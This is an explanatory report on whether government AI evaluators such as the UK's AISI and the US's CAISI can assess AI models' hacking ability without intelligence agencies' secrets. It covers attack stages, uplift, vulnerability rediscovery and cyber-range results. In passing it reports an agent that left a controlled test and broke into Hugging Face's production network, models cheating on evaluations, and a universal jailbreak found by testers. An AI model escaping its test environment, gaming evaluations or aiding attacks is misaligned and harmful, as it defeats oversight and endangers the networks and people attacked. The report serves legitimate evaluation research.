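# Can government evaluators credibly assess the hacking ability of AI models without operational secrets?

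## What is being assessed, and by whom?

Since late 2023, governments have been testing how well advanced AI models can attack computer systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of the government testing that the public can read about. Both are public evaluators, meaning government bodies that test AI models and normally publish at least some of their findings. Breaking into foreign networks is instead the job of intelligence agencies and military commands, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ. Those organizations keep secret their undisclosed vulnerabilities, tools and attack methods, and what they know about targets and rivals. These operational secrets are probably the deepest practical knowledge of hacking that exists, and public evaluators mostly have to judge AI models without being able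 to show any of it.

### The stages of an attack

A model's offensive cyber capability is its ability to carry out a cyberattack or help a person carry one out. An attacker first studies the target from outside, which is called reconnaissance, and looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in the software or in the way someone has set it up. The attacker then needs an exploit, the code or procedure that uses that flaw to gain access. The first machine an attacker gets into rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker next tries to gain higher privileges and move to other machines on the network, preferably without setting off alarms. The final goal might be to steal files, lock them for ransom or shut down a factory.

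This sequence is usually called the kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advises companies to map where along the chain an attacker gets stuck, because help at a bottleneck matters far more than help with a step the attacker could already manage. The chain also complicates testing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network and never reached the industrial machinery, so we can infer very little from the failure about how it would have done there.

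Much of the public worry concerns zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to anyone who could fix them. Nearly every member of the Forum treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major warning sign. But Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, argue that focusing on novel and spectacular abilities draws attention away from the common techniques that AI is already making easier to use. A case from February 2026 supports them. According to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with stolen credentials, against devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that the attacker needed a zero-day.

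### Three kinds of claim

Evaluators make three kinds of claim about a model: what it does alone, what it adds to a human attacker's abilities, and what danger results in the world. Much confusion comes from treating one kind of claim as another.

Solo performance is the easiest to test, since it needs only a model, a practice target and a way of scoring. AISI gave Mythos Preview a set of hacking puzzles and a simulated corporate network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model had solved before April 2025. It took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Stronger models have followed. Jackson and colleagues point out that evaluations generally establish only lower bounds on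 ability, because a model may fail at a task it can do if the testers give it too little time or the wrong tools.

Uplift is how much better a person performs with a model than without it. Measuring it means comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and the result depends heavily on who is tested. AI companies' own thresholds refer to people of different skill levels. In the Frontier Model Forum's compilation, Amazon's threshold concerned a "moderately skilled actor", while Microsoft's "High" level concerned a low-to-medium-skilled one. The frameworks generally left out the highly skilled, well-funded groups that intelligence agencies spend their time watching, though the Forum concedes that these groups may be able to do the greatest harm.

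How much uplift is too much? Most companies answer with adjectives. Jackson and colleagues criticize "meaningful", "material" and "significant" as words that invite subjective interpretation, often with no clear baseline for the comparison. A few developers have tried numbers: the startup Magic set its line at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure, and OpenAI once proposed a doubling of an operator's productivity, then removed it. Public methods are young too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first public draft on November 24, 2026, with comments open until the following February. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use for AI.)

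Real attacks do not always divide clearly into those a model carries out alone and those in which it assists a person. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic investigated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations within a month, which looks like dramatic uplift. By that November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work of an espionage campaign. That is close to a model acting alone, although the group had set it to work.

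How dangerous a model is in the world also depends on who can get hold of it, what safeguards limit its use, how quickly defenders fix their systems and whether anyone tries to misuse it. Jackson and colleagues write that the same capability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another. The argument over Mythos shows how easily claims about capability and danger are confused. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, cites skeptics who replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch.

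The skeptics' argument is much stronger about danger than about capability. A very capable model could be available for a few months without a major attack if its safeguards held, defenders patched in time or attackers were slow to adopt it. A high benchmark score also doesn't imply a disaster. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to infer actual risk from test performance among its open questions, and nobody seems to have answered it.

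A public evaluator with its own computers and enough time can learn a lot about how well a model hacks by itself, but judging how dangerous the model is requires knowing who is attacking whom, by what means and against what defenses. Agencies hold much of that information and do not publish it.

### The bodies involved

AISI is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, but publishes selectively and sometimes late. For example, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, drew on two years of testing.

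CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. NIST has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work uses the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's remit as leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, including in cybersecurity. The center publishes assessments of particular models and guidance on how to test.

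The NSA, part of the US Department of Defense, collects intelligence from foreign communications and computer systems and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It publishes defensive advice but very little about its own operations. US Cyber Command, the military command that fights in cyberspace, is also part of the Defense Department, which placed it under the NSA's director when it began work in 2010. GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, answers to the Foreign Secretary. Cyber Command and GCHQ also publish little about their operations.

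Two more bodies deal more directly with the public. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ that works on defense, routinely publishes warnings and guidance. The UK government describes it as the country's "national technical authority for cyber security" and wants AISI to build on its expertise. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. It publishes alerts and keeps a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using.

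The open bodies have some ties to the secret ones. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously GCHQ's chief AI officer. CAISI's remit includes coordinating with the Defense Department and the intelligence community on both methods and evaluations. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST and CISA worked with an NSA center to release ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. Public evaluators can therefore get some help from people who know the secrets, but an outsider usually can't tell how much of that help went into a given result.

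### Why governments want the answer

One use of these assessments is to inform decisions about releasing a model. AISI says that its access to models before release lets it support companies' safety decisions, and Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes American agreements for testing both before and after release. An evaluator that underrates a model's hacking ability may contribute to the wide release of a dangerous model, while one that overrates it may keep a useful tool from defenders, who need many of the same skills to find and fix flaws.

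An assessment can be less precise if its purpose is to warn defenders. AISI followed its Mythos results with advice to install security updates, control access properly and keep comprehensive logs. Following this advice would help an organization even if AISI had somewhat overestimated the model. The warning needs solid evidence that models can now exploit weak systems, and a handful of successful runs can provide it.

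Governments also want to know how capable their rivals' AI models are. CAISI's remit includes assessing adversaries' AI systems, and the publications NIST lists include assessments of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. An artificial test can work quite well for this purpose if it ranks the models correctly. It stops working once the best models can all pass it easily. AISI expects this to happen with simulated networks without defenses, which is one reason it plans harder ones.

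### Four tests of credibility

GAO reported in November 2026 that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing the offensive capabilities of generative AI. An informed outsider still has good reason to believe a result when the tests are valid, the testers are competent, the evidence is checkable and the assessment is independent.

A test is valid if it measures the ability that the evaluator makes a claim about. A test can be invalid even when the scoring works perfectly. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* points to a write-up on how AI models can cheat on evaluations, and a model that reaches the right answer by a shortcut earns the points without showing the skill. Validity also depends on the claim as much as on the test, since a puzzle about one kind of software flaw may measure that skill well but not the ability to run a whole campaign.

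Testers need to understand how real attackers work, or they will build the wrong tests. They also need to know how to get a model to perform at its best, or they will mistake their own poor setup for the model's limits. Lacking operational secrets plausibly hurts their understanding of attackers most. Getting the best performance from a model is an AI engineer's skill, and intelligence officers have no obvious advantage in it.

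Evidence is checkable when someone outside the evaluating body can examine it and ideally repeat the work. Jackson and colleagues want the design, scoring and difficulty of evaluations to be clear and preferably open to inspection. Current practice is some way from this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged, in a call for comments that closed in March 2026, that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". Openness is also harder in cyber testing, because a fully published test can leak into the training data of later models or teach attackers something.

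An assessment is independent if nobody with a stake in the result can steer it. AI developers are the obvious concern, since CAISI's agreements with them are voluntary and an evaluator that annoys a company might lose access to its next model. Governments also have a stake. Besides testing models, CAISI has instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to help ensure US dominance of international standards. This gives a reader in Paris or Beijing a reason to want evidence they can check themselves, though the instructions don't show that CAISI's assessments of Chinese models are wrong.

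A result can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. AISI had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023 and built the network itself, so there is little reason to doubt that its staff could run the exercise properly. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have triggered an alarm. The result is good evidence that the model can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access. It is not valid evidence that the model could take over a well-defended company, and AISI declined to draw that conclusion. An NSA test might use expert testers and realistic defenses but leave no evidence for outsiders to examine.

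## What do intelligence agencies know that public evaluators do not?

Evaluators can compare AI models without operational secrets. On AISI's simulated corporate network, Mythos Preview got further than Claude Opus 4.6. The NSA may well know a quicker way through that kind of network, but this wouldn't affect the comparison, because both models faced the same network. To follow a trend across models, an evaluator mainly needs tasks that stay fixed and are hard enough to separate the models. It is much harder to establish that a model is now better than the best state hackers, because the evaluator would need to know how good those hackers are, and that information isn't public.

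Most claims fall between these two, and whether an evaluator needs secrets to assess them depends on the kind of secret. Agencies have undisclosed vulnerabilities, attack tools and the infrastructure behind them, experience attacking defended targets, knowledge of rival states, classified networks to test on, and expert operators to compare a model with. They don't necessarily have better access to the models. In April 2026, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reported that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute both had access to Mythos Preview, while CISA did not.

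### Undisclosed vulnerabilities

The best public evidence of what an agency keeps to itself comes from a theft. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that almost everyone in the field attributes to the NSA. Caudill (2017) counted five releases, which included exploits and implants (software an attacker leaves on a machine). The most important release came on April 14, 2017, when the group published a large set of tools for breaking into Microsoft Windows (Roberts, 2017).

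One of them was EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA had reportedly used for about five years. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* cites a former official who told the Washington Post that the intelligence it brought in was "unreal". During those years, some officials wondered whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. The agency told Microsoft only after learning of the theft, about a month before the tools leaked, as Fortune (2017) reported. Microsoft released a fix before the leak, but the exploit still worked on machines whose owners hadn't installed it. Attackers soon used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record.

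Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, concluded that nobody else had independently discovered four of the NSA's five real zero-days. He counted eight Windows vulnerabilities in the April release and used dates in the files to put the theft in 2012 or 2013. Microsoft had already patched three of them by then. A fourth turned up in real attacks, and Microsoft patched it in 2014. The other four, including EternalBlue, stayed unpatched until the NSA disclosed them in early 2017. A commenter on the post rightly pointed out that we know only that nobody had announced them. Another country's agency could have found EternalBlue and kept it secret. Five flaws is also a very small sample, and the tools are now more than a decade old.

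Ablon and Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study for the American research organization RAND, drew on a much larger sample, a private dataset of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits came from a group of researchers referred to as BUSBY in the study. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, its members are active in the "gray and white markets", and governments buy on the gray market. So the dataset shows the kind of exploits an agency might hold, but not which ones any agency actually holds.

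The average exploit in the dataset lasted 6.9 years after someone first discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stock. The figure was below 1% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years. The researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit.

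In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found a higher rediscovery rate of 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser between 2009 and 2017 to 21.9% for Android phones in 2016 and 2017. But they studied disclosed flaws, which are probably easier to find than those sold privately. Ablon and Bogart suggest that researchers who disclose flaws and those who sell them privately look for different flaws with different methods. Ablon and Bogart's own figure of 5.7% is likely too low, because they could count a rediscovery only if the second finder went public. The true rate for an agency's stock could be well above that, but nobody outside the agency can say by how much.

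### What the rediscovery rate means for an evaluator

People usually argue about these numbers when debating whether governments should hoard vulnerabilities or report them. The numbers also bear on how much the public record resembles what the agencies hold, which is what matters to a public evaluator.

If the rate is high, an agency's secret flaws often become public after some delay, so an evaluator can build tests from recently disclosed flaws and be fairly confident that they resemble the secret ones. If the rate is low, the public record may be a poor sample of what agencies hold. A model that does well on published flaws might then do badly on the kind the NSA collects, and the evaluator would have no way to tell.

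How much this matters depends on why the rate is low. Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations, which could both be true. Flaws may be so plentiful that two people searching the same software rarely find the same one, or so hard to find that few people ever find them. If flaws are plentiful, an evaluator without secrets can test a model well by having it search current software, with suitable precautions. Every new flaw it finds is a zero-day, so no agency has to supply one. If flaws are very hard to find, assessment is harder, because a model could find many flaws but none that a top agency would want.

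An intelligence agency could run a test that nobody else can, by giving a model software with a secret flaw the agency already knows about and seeing whether the model finds it. Unlike the answers to a published test, the flaw has never been public, so the model can't have memorized it. But the result would be hard to interpret. If flaws are plentiful, a very capable model might find thirty others, miss the agency's one, and score zero. The agency would learn more about whether its own stock of secret flaws is in danger than about how good the model is.

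An evaluator needs access to an agency's stock of secret vulnerabilities to judge whether a model threatens that stock or finds flaws of the same quality, but not to establish that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in real software.

### Tools and experience

Ablon and Bogart distinguish an exploit, which only gets an attacker into a system, from an implant, which keeps the access open and carries out the operation. Agencies also need systems to control their implants and manage the data they collect. In written testimony to Congress, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the head of both the NSA and Cyber Command describes a shared suite of such systems, the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, on which many of Cyber Command's missions depend.

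Better tools can make the same model more capable, so a public evaluator that gives a model ordinary hacking tools will probably underestimate what the NSA or its Chinese counterpart could do with it. This is mostly not a problem when estimating what criminals could do. Few ransomware gangs have a state's toolkit, so a test with publicly available tools is more realistic for them.

Experience is harder to replace. Rudd told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in April that Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than the year before, and that it learns from real operations every day. He gave the same figures in his House testimony but didn't elaborate on them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). We can't tell how many were attacks, or how many met serious resistance. In his written statement,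 he was a little more specific about defense, reporting that the command's personnel went on more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions in 2025, in which they search a partner country's networks for intruders.

People who hack for intelligence agencies learn which actions set off alarms, how quickly defenders react and why attacks fail. Evaluators don't need this knowledge to claim that a model can take over a network with no defenders, but they do need it to claim that a model could stay hidden inside a well-defended company, if only to judge whether the defenders in their own test are any good.

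Private firms have this kind of experience too, since they regularly break into clients' networks by invitation. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, that AI agents built by his new firm, Armadin, can evade intrusion-detection software in under an hour. Mandia has a product to sell, so his figure deserves some caution, but people with his background are the obvious ones for a public evaluator to ask for help.

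Accidents also provide evidence. *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations* (Jamison, 2026) describes an agent that left a controlled OpenAI test and got into parts of the production network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Evaluators without a security clearance can conclude from this that a model can break into at least one real company. Experience helps in estimating how many others it could break into.

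### Rivals and classified networks

The NSA takes in vast amounts of data every day, including intercepted foreign communications (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). According to Rudd's statement, a primary source of Cyber Command's intelligence on cyber threats is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad.

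An evaluator needs this sort of knowledge for any claim about uplift to a state, because uplift depends on what the state's hackers can already do. A model that finds zero-days might transform a weak state's hacking program but add little to a strong one. An evaluator can, however, compare a Chinese model with an American one without knowing anything about Chinese hackers.

Agencies publish some of what they know about rivals. Hunt-forward missions often lead to the public release of malware samples, and in October 2026 the NSA (2026) joined the FBI and others in an advisory about Chinese government-linked hackers who target sensitive data. These publications can help an evaluator design realistic tests, but they describe operations that someone detected. They are likely to omit a rival's best work, so an evaluator who relied on them would probably underestimate the ability of top state hackers.

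For most public claims about a model's hacking ability, access to classified networks seems to be the agencies' least important advantage. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA has used Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks, which no outside body could do without the government's permission. But the results would mainly apply to military networks. An evaluator studying whether a model endangers hospitals or water companies would learn more from good copies of their networks.

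### How good are the human experts?

An evaluator would ideally test the claim that a model beats the best state hackers by having those hackers attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. AISI's estimate of how long a human would need to complete its simulated attack doesn't measure how well an NSA team would do.

In 2026, officials gave mixed assessments of their own workforces. Rudd told the Senate committee that his had "unparalleled expertise". Cyber Command's chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that its operators were "very well set for what they need right now". But at the same Senate hearing, Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, said that the department had largely got its cyber force to a "basic trained and qualified level" and now had to build mastery. She said operators need further training in subjects such as cloud computing,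 AI and industrial control systems. In his own written statement, Rudd called the force "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment". Otto (2026) reports in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* that the NSA's workforce faces mounting retirement pressure.

Leaders who want money from Congress have reasons both to praise their staff and to stress what they lack, so I wouldn't rely too much on either kind of remark.

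Still, Sutton's account is plausible, and it matters here because a typical Cyber Command operator and the NSA's best exploit developer would be very different benchmarks. A headline claim that a model had "beaten military hackers" would mean little unless we knew which of them it had beaten.

Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, has seen more of the agency's talent than any public evaluator is likely to. In *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026), he wrote that Mythos exceeded "almost every human practitioner alive" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But he published this in the week Anthropic announced the model and reports no head-to-head test, so it looks like an expert's interpretation of the company's results. A public evaluator could make a narrower but better-supported claim by paying experienced private-sector hackers to attempt its tasks. It could then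 say that a model beats those hackers, without making any claim about the NSA's.

### Do models that find zero-days close the gap?

The agencies' secrets may be losing their value. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found thousands of high-severity zero-days in about a month of internal testing. Intel 471's *How much does Anthropic's Mythos change enterprise security* reports that the model could find and exploit such flaws in every major operating system and web browser that Anthropic tested. BUSBY's researchers produced a little over 200 exploits in 14 years. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, since a flaw is not yet a working exploit, but the difference is still enormous.

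Writing exploits was expected to be harder for models than finding flaws. In late March 2026 Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies, told Otto that finding flaws had "gone exponential" but writing exploits that get past modern protections had not. He thought exploit writing might take another six months or a year to reach that point, and that models might produce exploits on the level of EternalBlue within a year. Less than two weeks later, Joyce described how Mythos had chained browser exploits and produced working demonstrations on the first try more than 80% of the time.

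This should also raise the rediscovery rate. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay by a co-author of Epoch AI's analysis of Mythos, describes a move from "sparse" to "dense" sampling. Finding vulnerabilities used to take so much scarce human labor that researchers examined only a small part of the world's software and seldom overlapped. If models can search nearly all of it, they will find many of the flaws that agencies are keeping secret, and software makers can fix them. RAND's figure of 5.7% a year dates from when people did this work and is probably out of date. Models' ability to find zero-days also helps public evaluators, because those zero-days are evidence of a model's ability, and the evaluator doesn't need a secret stockpile to compare them with.

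However, the agencies can use the same models. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a report that the NSA was using Mythos in offensive operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Rudd has set up a joint NSA and Cyber Command task force to get commercial AI onto their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that automated discovery could give countries with a lot of computing power a strategic advantage. Public evaluators may be falling further behind in understanding what a state can do with a model, even if they know more than they used to about the vulnerabilities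 it can find.

A more basic reply is that vulnerabilities were never most of what the agencies know. Ablon and Bogart write that many offensive operations, perhaps most, use flaws that are already public. An agency that lost all its zero-days would still have its tradecraft, the practical skill of getting in, staying unnoticed and getting out. It would also still know its targets, and a model doesn't gain that knowledge by finding a bug in a web browser. Novotny told Axios, for example, that if Cyber Command trained a model to hack an entire country, it would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools.

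A model may acquire some knowledge of its target in other ways. Mandia says that an agent inside a network can read the manuals and technical documents faster than any human and design an attack for the particular control systems it finds there. Models are therefore probably reducing agencies' advantage in knowledge that an intruder can gather inside the network. It is much harder for them to acquire what an agency learned from years of intercepted communications, or from failed operations that never became public.

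The loss of states' monopoly on zero-days matters more for criminals. Jamison reports that Dave Luber, another former NSA cybersecurity director, told Nextgov that zero-days were once mainly the business of nation states but that ransomware groups could now gain greater access to them. Public evaluators are at little disadvantage in assessing whether a model gives a ransomware group that access, because they can test the model with the tools such a group would have, on the software its victims use.

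## How do public evaluators test a model?

To test how well a model can hack, an evaluator needs a version of the model that won't refuse, software that lets it act on a computer, tasks for it to attempt and a way to score its attempts. Public evaluators can get all of this without an intelligence agency's help, though at a few points an agency's secrets would change the result.

### Getting a model that will cooperate

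AI companies design their public models to refuse many hacking requests. A refusal earns no points, just like a failed attempt, so the scores don't distinguish between them. Evaluators therefore ask for safeguards-off access, meaning access to a version of the model whose refusals and filters the company has disabled for testing.

Evaluators may leave some of a model's safeguards on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared a Chinese model with leading American ones, distinguishes system-level safeguards, such as separate classifiers that block dangerous requests, from refusals trained into the model itself. CAISI tested the strongest American models without the system-level safeguards but with the trained refusals, so some of these models could be slightly better at hacking than their scores suggest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*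 (2026) reports that Britain's AISI similarly tested Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. At the time, AISI also normally gave models internet access in its cyber tests, but it no longer does.

A safeguards-off score measures what a model could do for an attacker who has bypassed its safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that expert testers found a way to prompt GPT-5.5 past its safeguards, a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

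Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through its developer, so evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without permission. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

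Operational secrets make no difference at this stage. An agency might have more influence over a company than AISI does, but it wouldn't come from knowing about zero-days.

A language model only produces text, so the evaluator needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory. CAISI uses a simple one called a ReAct agent, which comes with AISI's testing framework, Inspect. The model chooses a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of budget.

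### Narrow tasks

AISI's narrow tasks each test a particular hacking skill, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), breaking into websites, or finding and exploiting a vulnerability. AISI had 95 of these tasks when it tested GPT-5.5 and now has 96. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four tiers of tasks, based on the experience a person would need. The easiest tier suits a "technical non-expert" such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks call for roughly one to three years in cybersecurity, practitioner tasks for three to ten, and expert tasks for more than ten.

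In a typical task, the model connects to a vulnerable server where testers have hidden a string of characters called the flag. The model has to exploit the server's weakness to reach the flag, and a program then checks whether it has returned the right string. AISI usually runs each task five times and averages the success rates within a tier. On the two harder tiers, each attempt can use up to 50 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

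On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch. AISI had earlier put Mythos Preview at 73%. The four percentages match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes in 105 attempts, so there were probably 21 expert tasks with five attempts at each. If so, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by only three successes, which is too few to call it the better hacker. The gap between these two models and the other two is much more convincing.

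The puzzles can also show how models are improving. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 puzzles. It counted a puzzle as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts, so a single lucky success was not enough. Newer models could reach harder puzzles, solved the ones within reach more consistently and used fewer tokens to do so.

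A flag is easy to grade, but a model that gets most of the way earns no credit. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's cyber team, describes several ways around this. Testers can break a task into checkpoints, or have another program read the record of a run and summarize where the model got stuck. Experts also give the model hints to see how much help it needs to solve a hard task, which AISI calls probing. Some probing is more open-ended. A tester might play an unsophisticated criminal and ask the model to talk through an attack, or judge the quality of malware it writes.

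An agency's secrets wouldn't change scores on the existing puzzles, since a flag is either right or wrong, but they could change which puzzles are in the suite. AISI began commissioning its own puzzles in 2023, partly because people post solutions to public ones online and partly because it thought it understood the relevant risks better than the people who design hacking competitions. An agency might understand them better still, and could suggest skills that nobody outside has thought to test. Secret experience would probably help more with probing, which relies on the tester's judgment. Someone who has written malware for a government would know better than most people whether a model's malware would work against a real target.

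### Cyber ranges

Puzzles also lack much of what makes attacking a company difficult. Ghanem explained that they typically run on a handful of Linux machines that can all connect to one another, with few false leads and little need to explore. Much of a real attack is tedious searching, which puzzle designers leave out because players would find it boring. He thought these boring parts would probably show the most informative differences between models and humans.

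AISI therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to chain many steps together. It runs them as virtual machines on its own servers, so it can include Windows computers and put firewalls between parts of the network. The security company SpecterOps helped, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI's thanks for its "expertise in designing and building" them. SpecterOps sells ranges and so has a reason to advertise this, but the quote shows that AISI could buy some of the knowledge it needed from a private firm.

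AISI's first two ranges are The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones is the simulated corporate network from AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. The attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines on 4 subnets (separate sections of the network). Cooling Tower is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with a foothold inside the network, and AISI counts how many steps it completes.

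*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used both ranges to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Cooling Tower was much harder. The most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of its 7 steps, and none got past the third.

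The models also did better with more tokens. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget. In other words, each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and, in AISI's later comparison with Mythos Preview, 16 steps with 100 million. This gives a rough formula:

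steps ≈ 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(tokens / 10 million)

Doubling the token budget would add about 1.9 steps. If this trend continued, Opus 4.6 would need about 38 billion tokens to complete all 32 steps. It probably wouldn't continue, because a model may get stuck on a step that it can't do with any budget. But Mythos Preview completed the range with no more than 100 million tokens, so switching to a better model helped far more than any realistic budget increase would.

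The number of steps completed is an imperfect measure of progress because some steps take much longer than others. In the best run by any of the seven models, Opus 4.6 or an older model completed 22 of 32 steps (69%). Those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours (43%) that AISI estimated a human expert would need for the whole attack. AISI has since raised that estimate to 20 hours, so the human figure is uncertain.

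Results have improved quickly since the paper. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received after its first tests, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts (2 of 10 in AISI's earlier report) but did not complete Cooling Tower. By the summer, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed The Last Ones, according to a joint assessment by CAISI and AISI (CAISI, 2026). The best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, and the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average. We can no longer learn much about the strongest models from The Last Ones. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had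 solved a much harder range in every completed run.

An agency that has broken into many companies would know which of the 32 steps usually stop an intruder, and whether real networks tend to have more such steps. This knowledge would help AISI decide what a completed run means for an actual company, but it wouldn't affect the comparisons between models or budgets.

### Drawing out what a model can do

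A poor setup can make an able model fail, so test scores are usually only lower bounds on ability. Evaluators raise the bound through elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best.

The token budget can greatly affect a test's result. None of the models AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could take over the network. Small budgets understate a model's ability most on long tasks, which need the most tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

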